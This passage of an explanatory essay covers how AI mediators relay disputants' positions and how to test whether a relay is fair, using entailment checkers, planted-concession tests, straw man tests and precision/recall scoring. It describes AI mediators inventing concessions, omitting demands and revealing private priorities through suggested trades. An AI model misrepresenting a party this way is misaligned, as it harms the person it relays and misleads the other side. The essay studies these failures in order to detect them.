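Here *b* and *s* are the lists of points the buyer and seller gave to the issues. *IP* is zero if both have the same priorities and rises as their priorities diverge. A seller with the average preferences in this experiment would have an *IP* of only 0.08, because the refund was the top priority for both sides. A seller who gave 70 points to getting the buyer's review removed, and 10 to each of the other issues, would have an *IP* of 0.59.

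AI mediators' advantage over human mediators in joint points grew by 0.37 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the room for trades (*IP*). This just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). The effect was significant for the seller's own points but not for the buyer's.

The disputes ended without a deal 47% of the time with an AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. So the experiment provides good evidence that AI mediators can calm people, weaker evidence that they find better trades, and no clear evidence that they settle more disputes.

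Hale and Gratch recorded settlements, points, emotions and the kinds of message that mediators sent, including those that showed active listening. They didn't check whether a mediator's account of a position matched what the party had said. The sellers may have calmed down partly because the mediator made the buyer sound milder than the buyer was.

In one message, an AI mediator restated the parties' positions and suggested a settlement in the same sentence. It began, "I'm hearing Buyer wants a full or partial refund," listed some of each side's other demands, and then asked whether both would consider a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for return shipping. Shipping wasn't one of the four issues in the dispute. The mediator presented it as a question, so it didn't misquote anyone, but a seller reading quickly might think the buyer had offered to pay.

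*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, an earlier study from the same group, didn't test accuracy either. Hale, Kim and colleagues asked 106 people to compare interventions by GPT-4 and by novice human mediators, without telling them which was which, and 71 chose GPT-4's. The participants rated the interventions on timing, justification and whether they made a resolution more likely. They were observers, so they had no position of their own for the mediator to misstate.

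### How a suggested trade can reveal a priority

The AI mediators suggested a trade at 38% of their opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Both could see each side's points, so their suggestions could reveal private information.

Suppose the seller who gave 70 points to getting the buyer's review removed has publicly refused any refund. The mediator then asks, "Would you both consider a full refund in exchange for removing the buyer's review?" If the buyer knows that the mediator can see the seller's priorities, the question is a strong hint that the seller would accept, so the buyer can hold out for more.

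| Deal | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund; the buyer removes their review | 57 | 80 | 137 |
| The same, but the seller also removes their own review and apologizes | 86 | 70 | 156 |

In this example, the seller loses 10 points because of the hint, but the joint score goes up because the buyer gains 29. A researcher who looked only at joint points would conclude that the mediator had done well.

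A defender of the third view could reply that the seller still gets 70 points and would have got none if the buyer had walked away. That is a good reason to suggest trades, but the seller might have preferred to risk holding out, and the mediator made that decision for them. The mediator could avoid this by asking the seller privately first. It could also work only from what the parties have told each other, although it would then probably miss some good trades.

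A mediator who suggests a trade can also imply a concession that nobody has made. If the mediator proposes a partial refund, the seller may assume the buyer has already agreed to settle for one. The mediator can prevent this by adding, "This is my suggestion, and neither of you has agreed to it."

### Statements written to win agreement

The best-known experiment on AI mediation used political opinions, not personal disputes. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part in the experiments in 2023. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the system works:

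1. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines these rankings as in an election.
4. People criticize the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new one.

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterward. The original team got similar results with a representative sample of the UK population, but this was not an independent replication.

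Unlike Hale and Gratch, the team examined how fairly the system represented people. The system's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the statements it revised after people's criticism gave minority opinions too much weight. These findings describe the balance between groups within a shared statement, but they don't show whether any one person's position was represented accurately.

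The system also selects the statements people are most likely to endorse, and Tessler and colleagues report that this step did the most to win people's support. Someone may endorse a statement that leaves out what they care about most. That can be a reasonable compromise when a group wants a single shared statement, but in a relay it would hide from the seller the demand most likely to prevent a deal.

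Critics have questioned whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes an argument by Volpe, who points out that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the system is named, did not think deliberation should be organized to produce consensus. Volpe worries that a system designed for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to speak for themselves. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimize already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. A mediator makes a similar choice when it turns an accusation into a sum of money to bargain over.

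Participants in these experiments could at least criticize a draft and vote on the revision, which people whose messages are relayed usually can't do. But *Habermolt* (2026) argues that the main limit on such systems is that people must read, write and keep coming back, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save effort, but reading and replying is also how people find out that a system has misrepresented them.

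### What working mediators say

For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. Sixteen of the 21 were interested in an AI co-mediator that could support a session without taking it over.

One of them, Ivy, wanted a tool to rephrase angry remarks. Her example was a parent who says, "screw you, you know you were supposed to pick up the kids." The tool would change this to "we need to talk. I thought you were picking up our child." The new version is calmer, but it drops the accusation that the other parent knew about the pickup, adds a request to talk, and turns "the kids" into one child. Ivy was only improvising, but her example shows how easily someone concentrating on tone can change the facts.

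Another mediator, Lina, described a case in which an AI suggested a settlement figure that neither party had proposed. The number "became a bit of a problem" because the parties fixated on it and the talks stalled.

Mediators also expect people to change their minds. Leo said people start out fixed in their positions and begin to shift if mediation is working. Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that an AI that treats early preferences as permanent could hold people to positions they are leaving behind. Sellers' preferences may have shifted in the jersey experiment, where they divided their points again after the dispute and the two rankings agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58). A mediator relying on the first ranking could suggest a trade the seller no longer wanted.

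Passing on exactly what people say can cause trouble too. Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined an AI that displays both sides' demands on a screen to help them reach a deal. If a lawyer makes an extreme demand as a tactic, the AI would show it alongside sincere demands, making it look just as legitimate. The mediator would then have to either leave it up or remove it and visibly take sides. Nobody has built or tested this design, but human mediators face the same choice whenever they suspect someone is bluffing.

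Guessing at people's reasons is no safer. Caleb gave the example of someone who asks for the temperature to be turned down. They might be upset about an uncle who died of pneumonia three years earlier. In that case, a mediator who told the other side that this person was worried about comfort or the heating bill would be wrong, even though the guess was sensible.

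## How to test whether a position was represented fairly

Most tests of an AI mediator's relay favor one or another of the four views, so the same relay can pass one test and fail another.

| Test | What it compares the relay with | View it favors | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript check | The person's words | First | Omissions and misleading emphasis |
| Straw man test | What the words support in context | Second | Demands the relay leaves out |
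| Recipient test | What readers of the original message understand | Second | Misunderstandings the original also causes |
| Judgment by allies | What people on the same side would say | Third | Views peculiar to this person |
| Endorsement | The person's own opinion of the relay | Fourth | Errors the person likes or overlooks |

### Checking a relay against the transcript

An entailment checker is a program that classifies each claim in a summary as entailed by the source, contradicted by it, or neither. A strict checker accepts only entailed claims. The table shows what it would do with four relays of the buyer's message about the jersey.

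| What the mediator tells the seller | Entailed? | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| "The buyer won't remove the review for nothing." | Yes | Yes |
| "The buyer seems open to removing the review if compensated." | No | Yes |
| "The buyer will remove the review for a refund." | No | No |
| "The buyer wants a partial refund," with no mention of the apology or the seller's review | Yes | No |

The checker does not distinguish a fair implicature from an invented promise, because the buyer's words entail neither. It also accepts the last relay, because everything in it is true.

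The omission is easier to fix, because the checker can also look for each of the buyer's claims in the relay. According to Walton and Macagno, the Indian group SaveTheInternet.in did this by hand in 2015, when it accused the telecom regulator of doctoring a quotation from *The Economist* about equal treatment of internet traffic. The group put the regulator's version beside the original articles, with the regulator's insertions in red and its deletions in orange. A mediator could show a party the same kind of comparison.

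Subtle additions are harder to detect. Ferracane and colleagues tested automatic detectors on the dialogue summaries their linguists had marked, including the one that called Johnny "their son". They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a detector catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Summaries by older models | Summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca |
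|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval, which uses questions and answers | 45% | 40% |
| SummaC-Conv, which checks entailment | 51% | 47% |
| ChatGPT, asked whether the summary is consistent | 72% | 62% |
| ChatGPT, asked about each type of error separately | 76% | 70% |

The entailment checker did no better than guessing. ChatGPT did better, but it caught fewer problems in summaries by language models, which a mediator would use, than in summaries by older models. The best method was also poor at locating errors. Only about a third of what it flagged matched the linguists' markings, and it missed about two thirds of what they had marked.

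These detectors are at least two years old, and current models probably do better. But part of the difficulty would remain, because the two linguists often disagreed about which words were wrong. Their instructions exempted common knowledge and logical inferences, and people disagree about what counts as either. The best detector had a similar exemption. After listing suspect passages, ChatGPT rated the evidence for each from 1 to 5 and cleared those that scored 5, to avoid flagging conclusions that needed only common sense.

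In a dispute, the checker needs a third category between "entailed" and "unsupported". It could first determine whether the buyer's words entail a claim. If they don't, it could check whether a reasonable reader would take the buyer to have meant it, and whether the relay marks it as an interpretation. "Seems open to" would then pass and "will remove for a refund" would fail. Deciding what a reasonable reader would take the buyer to mean requires judgment, so someone has to test how well the checker does it.

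### Planting a change to test the checker

One way to test a checker is to give it a text with a known error. Kaliutau (2026) did this in *Same Change, Different Meaning* by changing one expression of certainty, frequency or precision in each of 80 short passages, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent".

Four language models then judged whether the altered passage kept the meaning of the original. They did so under three conditions:

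- **Bare edit:** the rest of the passage stayed the same.
- **Rewrite:** another model, Gemma 4 31B, reworded everything except the altered sentence.
- **Checklist:** the judges saw the same rewrite, with instructions to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, and the difference between possible and necessary.

The judges should have rejected the altered passage every time. The table shows how often they approved it.

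| Judge | Bare edit | Rewrite | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

Among passages that received a verdict in both conditions, rewording the text around a change raised false approvals by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points, depending on the judge. The checklist then cut false approvals by 24.0 to 76.0 points. No judge caught a change in the reworded passage after missing it when the surrounding text was left alone.

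One edit changed "often" to "always" in the sentence "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the edit when only that word changed, because it altered the claim's meaning. Without the checklist, it approved a rewrite containing the same change, calling it a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" that left the overall meaning alone. With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite. So DeepSeek had identified the change without the checklist but had not counted it as an error.

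This matters for relays because a mediator normally rewords everything. A person comparing the buyer's message with a fluent summary might spot a single altered word if the rest were identical, but it is harder to notice when all the wording has changed.

In Kaliutau's study, the rewriting model was supposed to change only the wording around the planted error, but 20 of the 24 rewrites reviewed seemed to contain some other change. The increase therefore reflects the whole rewrite, not just that wording. In one passage, the planted error was less clear because the next sentence gave an exception to "always". The study also used only one rewriting model, one set of prompts and four fairly small judges, and 36 of the 960 planned judgments were missing. Only three of the eight comparisons met the preset standards for completeness and controls, although all eight pointed the same way whatever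 the missing judgments would have been.

The study also can't show how often the checklist leads judges to reject good paraphrases, because its only acceptable passages were copies with a different heading. Even so, GLM rejected eight of those 77 copies when it had the checklist.

### Planting a concession

A version of this test for disputes would start with an accurate account of a person's position and add a concession the person never made. Another model would then reword the rest, and the checker would have to find the concession.

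| Planted change | Accurate relay | Altered relay |
|---|---|---|
| A condition becomes a promise | "Won't remove the review without compensation" | "Will remove the review if compensated" |
| A tentative offer becomes firm | "Would consider changing the review" | "Has agreed to change the review" |
| A demand disappears | "Wants a refund and an apology" | "Wants only a refund" |
| A proposal changes owner | "The mediator suggested returning the jersey" | "The buyer offered to return the jersey" |

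Changes to a person's position can look like ordinary bargaining. In a simulated dispute over a jersey in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), the buyer says that if the seller sincerely apologizes and removes their review, "I'll consider adjusting my review without asking for a refund." A message from the seller begins, "Since you're dropping the refund demand". If a mediator repeated the seller's version, the buyer would appear to have given up the refund before getting anything in return.

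The test should also include relays that the checker ought to approve. Some would be faithful paraphrases, and others would present an implied meaning as an interpretation, such as "seems open to removing the review". A checker that rejected every relay would catch all the planted concessions, so researchers should report false approvals and false rejections separately.

Kaliutau's checklist would also need changing, since it counts any added claim as an error, even a fair implicature. A checklist for disputes might cover who made each offer, on what conditions and how firmly, and whether the list of demands is complete.

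### The nine-step test for a straw man

Walton and Macagno's test was mentioned earlier as a safeguard for the second view. It puts the burden of proof on whoever attributes a position to someone else. Here it is applied to the relay "The buyer will remove the review for a refund":

1. Identify the attributed proposition. It is that a refund is enough to get the review removed.
2. Decide whether it is a conclusion, a premise or the link between them. Walton and Macagno designed the test for arguments. In a negotiation, the nearest equivalent is a term of the deal.
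3. Find the person's own words. The buyer wrote, "I can't remove my review without compensation," and then asked for a partial refund, an apology and the removal of the seller's review.
4. If there are no such words, the person making the attribution has to find some. The mediator has the message, so the test moves on.
5. If they can't find any, the attribution fails. This doesn't apply here either.
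6. Compare the two. The buyer stated a necessary condition and three demands, whereas the relay has a sufficient condition and one demand.
7. Try to derive the attributed proposition from the original. The context supports the idea that compensation could get the review removed. It doesn't support the idea that a refund alone would.
8. If the two aren't close enough to be equivalent, the attribution is a straw man. This is the result for the relay.
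9. If they are close enough, it isn't. "The buyer seems open to removing the review if compensated" would reach this step.

In the relay, the mediator attributes a commitment to the buyer that the buyer didn't make. This isn't yet a straw man, because the mediator isn't attacking the buyer, but it would become one if the seller used it to accuse the buyer of going back on an offer.

It is difficult to decide what counts as "close enough". Walton and Macagno discuss Al Gore's statement in a 1999 interview, "I took the initiative in creating the Internet." His critics reported that he claimed to have invented it. In Gore's defense, saying that Franklin Roosevelt took the initiative in creating the atomic bomb does not imply that he built it. But if someone says that Theodore Roosevelt took the initiative in opening a court at The Hague, it is natural to conclude that he opened it.

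Walton and Macagno point to the rest of Gore's answer, which was about his work in Congress and the measures he had promoted there, and this context favors the political reading. His critics could claim at most that the sentence was ambiguous, and then they should have given their audience a reason for choosing the less obvious meaning. The same rule would help a mediator. If the buyer's words allow two readings and the mediator can't give a reason from the conversation for preferring one, it should leave both open when it relays them.

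Walton and Macagno also treat any result as provisional, because someone may later offer a better interpretation of the original. The test is therefore more useful for settling a complaint about one relayed message than for scoring thousands of them.

### Asking the person

The most direct test is to ask the buyer whether the relay represents them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports a similar test of public opinion summaries. For the study, 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of ten questions and then read a model's summary of other people's opinions. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary represented their own view, and how informative, neutral and suitable for policymaking it was.

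The researchers then asked language models to give the same ratings from the same material. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's ratings (1 is perfect agreement) never exceeded 0.4 on any of the four questions. Averaged across the questions, the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20, while a much smaller model trained on the human ratings reached about 0.48. A developer who asks a model whether a person would feel represented therefore gets a poor substitute for that person's answer.

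These participants were judging whether a summary allowed for a view like theirs. None of them had written the opinions it was based on, so they couldn't say whether it misquoted those opinions. The buyer could say whether a summary was accurate, but for the reasons already given, a "yes" is weak evidence that it was.

Planted changes can show how weak the buyer's approval is as evidence that a relay was fair. A researcher could give the buyer several relays in random order, one accurate, one with a flattering addition and one with a false concession, and ask the buyer to correct each. If the buyer approves the false concession, their approval of the real relay is little evidence that it was fair. This would be safest in a simulated dispute, where an unnoticed concession harms nobody.

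### Asking the recipient

A relay can be accurate and still mislead, so it also helps to find out what the seller took from it. After reading the relay, the seller could answer questions such as these:

- Would the buyer remove the review in return for a refund and nothing else?
- Has the buyer offered to return the jersey?
- What else does the buyer want?

The seller would answer each of the first two questions with "yes", "no" or "the buyer hasn't said". Based on the buyer's first message, the right answer to both is "the buyer hasn't said".

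Some sellers would get these wrong even if they read the buyer's own words. The researchers should give the original message to a second group and compare the two groups' answers. If 30% of people who read the message thought a refund alone would be enough, but 70% of people who read the relay did, the relay would have caused much of the misunderstanding.

This test catches mistakes that a transcript check misses, such as an accurate but selective quotation that leads the seller to think the buyer doesn't want an apology. It also allows fair implications, since a reader of the original message would infer them too. But it can't show whether the buyer meant what most readers understood, so researchers also need the buyer's answers to the same questions.

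### Asking the person's allies

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an ideological Turing test on Econlib in 2011. It adapts Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human, to check whether people can state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its proponents would. Caplan suggested joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal.

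Econlib describes a 1972 study in which students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War wrote statements for both sides. Each side rejected more of the statements its opponents had written for it than of the statements its own members had written.

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) ran a larger version in the UK with veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Six hundred people gave three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. An argument passed the absolute test if raters who held the position agreed or strongly agreed with it. It passed the relative test if they rated it at least as highly as the average argument from their own side, with that average rounded to the nearest point on the scale.

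| Who wrote the argument, and for which side | Passed the absolute test | Passed the relative test |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans, writing as non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans, writing as vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents, writing as supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters, writing as opponents | 49% | 54% |
| Brexit supporters, writing as opponents | 46% | 64% |
| Brexit opponents, writing as supporters | 44% | 66% |

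Non-vegans rated arguments from other non-vegans only 4.49 out of 7 on average. Vegans did as well as anyone against that baseline, although they seem to understand non-vegans badly by the absolute test. Tests of a relay need a baseline too. If the buyer's friends give the relay a mediocre rating, researchers should check how those friends rate the buyer's own message.

Brand and colleagues also removed insults before anyone rated the arguments, changing "They are one of those idiots who thinks they will become magnetic" to "I think I will become magnetic". This was sensible for a study of reasons, but a test of whether a position was relayed fairly should leave insults in, because contempt can make a summary unfair.

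### Typical members and particular people

A mediator's account of a person's position can sound like something that person's side would say and still be wrong about the person. *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, from Experimental History, describes an American experiment in which people couldn't tell real members of their own party from opponents pretending to be members. The pretenders needed only a plausible reason for belonging to the party. A mediator could sound convincing in the same way by writing that a landlord wants more rent, even if this landlord would rather keep a good tenant.

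*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can pass for a particular person. The model drew on ten years of private messages from one of the researchers. A friend or colleague of that researcher chatted with two hidden participants and had to choose which one was the researcher. Judges picked the researcher over the model in 13 of 20 rounds. In 7 of 10 other rounds, they picked the model over a friend who was impersonating the researcher. With so few rounds, both results could easily be due to chance.

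Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a study in which models that imitated a person were far better at convincing strangers than acquaintances. In another study they describe, models given each participant's answers to more than 500 questions predicted that participant's other answers only weakly, with a correlation of 0.20. Allies who judge a relay should therefore know the person as well as agree with them.

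Even close friends may judge whether a message sounds like the person instead of whether it states their position accurately. In games between humans, people looked for familiar vocabulary, personality and biographical facts as well as views. Friends would immediately see that the buyer had not written a third-person relay, but they might miss a false concession in one that imitated the buyer's style. Style can also reveal that a model wrote something. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports experiments in which people identified whether a human or a model had written a justification more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time.

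Tone was also a problem when Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, made an early attempt at Caplan's test by writing as a liberal. More readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he attributed this partly to using little aggressive rhetoric. His readers also knew he was a libertarian.

Researchers could reduce these problems by turning both the buyer's message and the relay into plain lists of claims and asking the buyer's friends to mark any claim the buyer wouldn't make. Someone would have to check the lists against the originals, since rewording can hide the changes the test is meant to detect. The friends would still favor a well-put argument that the buyer never made, so this test suits the third view.

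### Testing whether both sides get equal treatment

One of Anthropic's goals for Claude is to pass the ideological Turing test, which means describing each side's views in ways "that side would recognize and support". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) evaluates the narrower question of whether models give opposing sides equally helpful, detailed and well-supported responses. Researchers gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, with each pair approaching the same topic from opposing sides, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the paired responses.

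Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have replaced most of these. The method is still useful, but it doesn't involve asking Democrats or Republicans whether they recognize their views, so a model could score well by misrepresenting both sides equally.

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the even-handedness grades, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. However, graders can be consistent and still be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader could similarly approve a mediator's polite message that leaves out the buyer's main demand.

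OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes an evaluation that uses realistic, open-ended questions and covers ChatGPT's written answers. This evaluation, too, tests how a model discusses politics, not how accurately it reports one person's position to another.

The person asking can also affect how a position is represented. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that ten models shifted their stance on political topics in response to a user's terminology, assumptions or stated ideology. A mediator's assistant might similarly give a harsher account of the buyer when the seller sounds angry. To test for this, researchers could pose as the buyer, the seller and a neutral mediator, ask the assistant to relay the same message each time, and compare the commitments in the three versions. They could also swap the parties' names and roles without changing the wording of their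 messages.

### Counting additions and omissions

To compare the treatment of two parties, researchers need a score for each. One method is to have both people list their commitments before they see the relay, so that it can't influence them. Someone else then lists the commitments that the relay attributes to each person and counts the matches. This gives two measures:

*precision* = matches / commitments in the relay

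*recall* = matches / commitments the person listed

Low precision means that the relay adds commitments, and low recall means that it leaves them out.

In this invented example, a tenant and a landlord are arguing about a leaking ceiling. The tenant lists 8 commitments and the relay attributes 10 to the tenant, of which 6 match. Precision is 6/10, or 0.60, and recall is 6/8, or 0.75. The landlord lists 10 commitments and the relay attributes 8 to the landlord, of which 6 match, so precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.60.

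| | Tenant | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| False concessions | 2 | 0 |
| Other additions | 2 | 2 |
| Omissions | 2 | 4 |
| Total errors | 6 | 6 |
| Weighted errors | 16 | 8 |

The mediator treats the tenant worse than the landlord, even though it makes six errors about each and both score 0.67 on F1, the usual way of averaging precision and recall. It tells the landlord that the tenant would accept half the rent reduction and withdraw a complaint to the city, but the tenant has offered neither. It leaves out some details of the landlord's position but makes no concessions on the landlord's behalf.

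In the last row, a false concession counts as five points, any other addition as two and an omission as one. These weights are only illustrative, but there is a good reason to weight a false concession most heavily. If the mediator forgets to mention that the tenant is home after five, the tenant can bring it up later with little harm done. If the mediator says the tenant would accept half the reduction, the landlord will probably start bargaining from there, and the tenant will seem to be backing out when they correct it.

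Some omissions also deserve the heavier weight. If a mediator appears to list everything the tenant wants but leaves out the rent reduction, it has in effect conceded the reduction. Leaving out a warning that the ceiling might collapse could be worse than any concession.

The method depends on the lists, and one person might count "a refund and an apology" as one commitment while another counts two. Two people should therefore do the matching independently, using the same rules for both parties. They should match strength as well as subject, so "would consider a smaller reduction" doesn't match "will accept a smaller reduction". They should also check additions against the transcript, because a person may leave something they plainly conveyed, such as a threat, off their list.

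A single dispute provides too little data to show that a mediator favors one side, because one more match in place of an addition would raise the tenant's precision from 0.60 to 0.70. Researchers would need to score many disputes, choose the weights before seeing the results, and check whether the mediator repeatedly attributes false concessions to the same kind of party.
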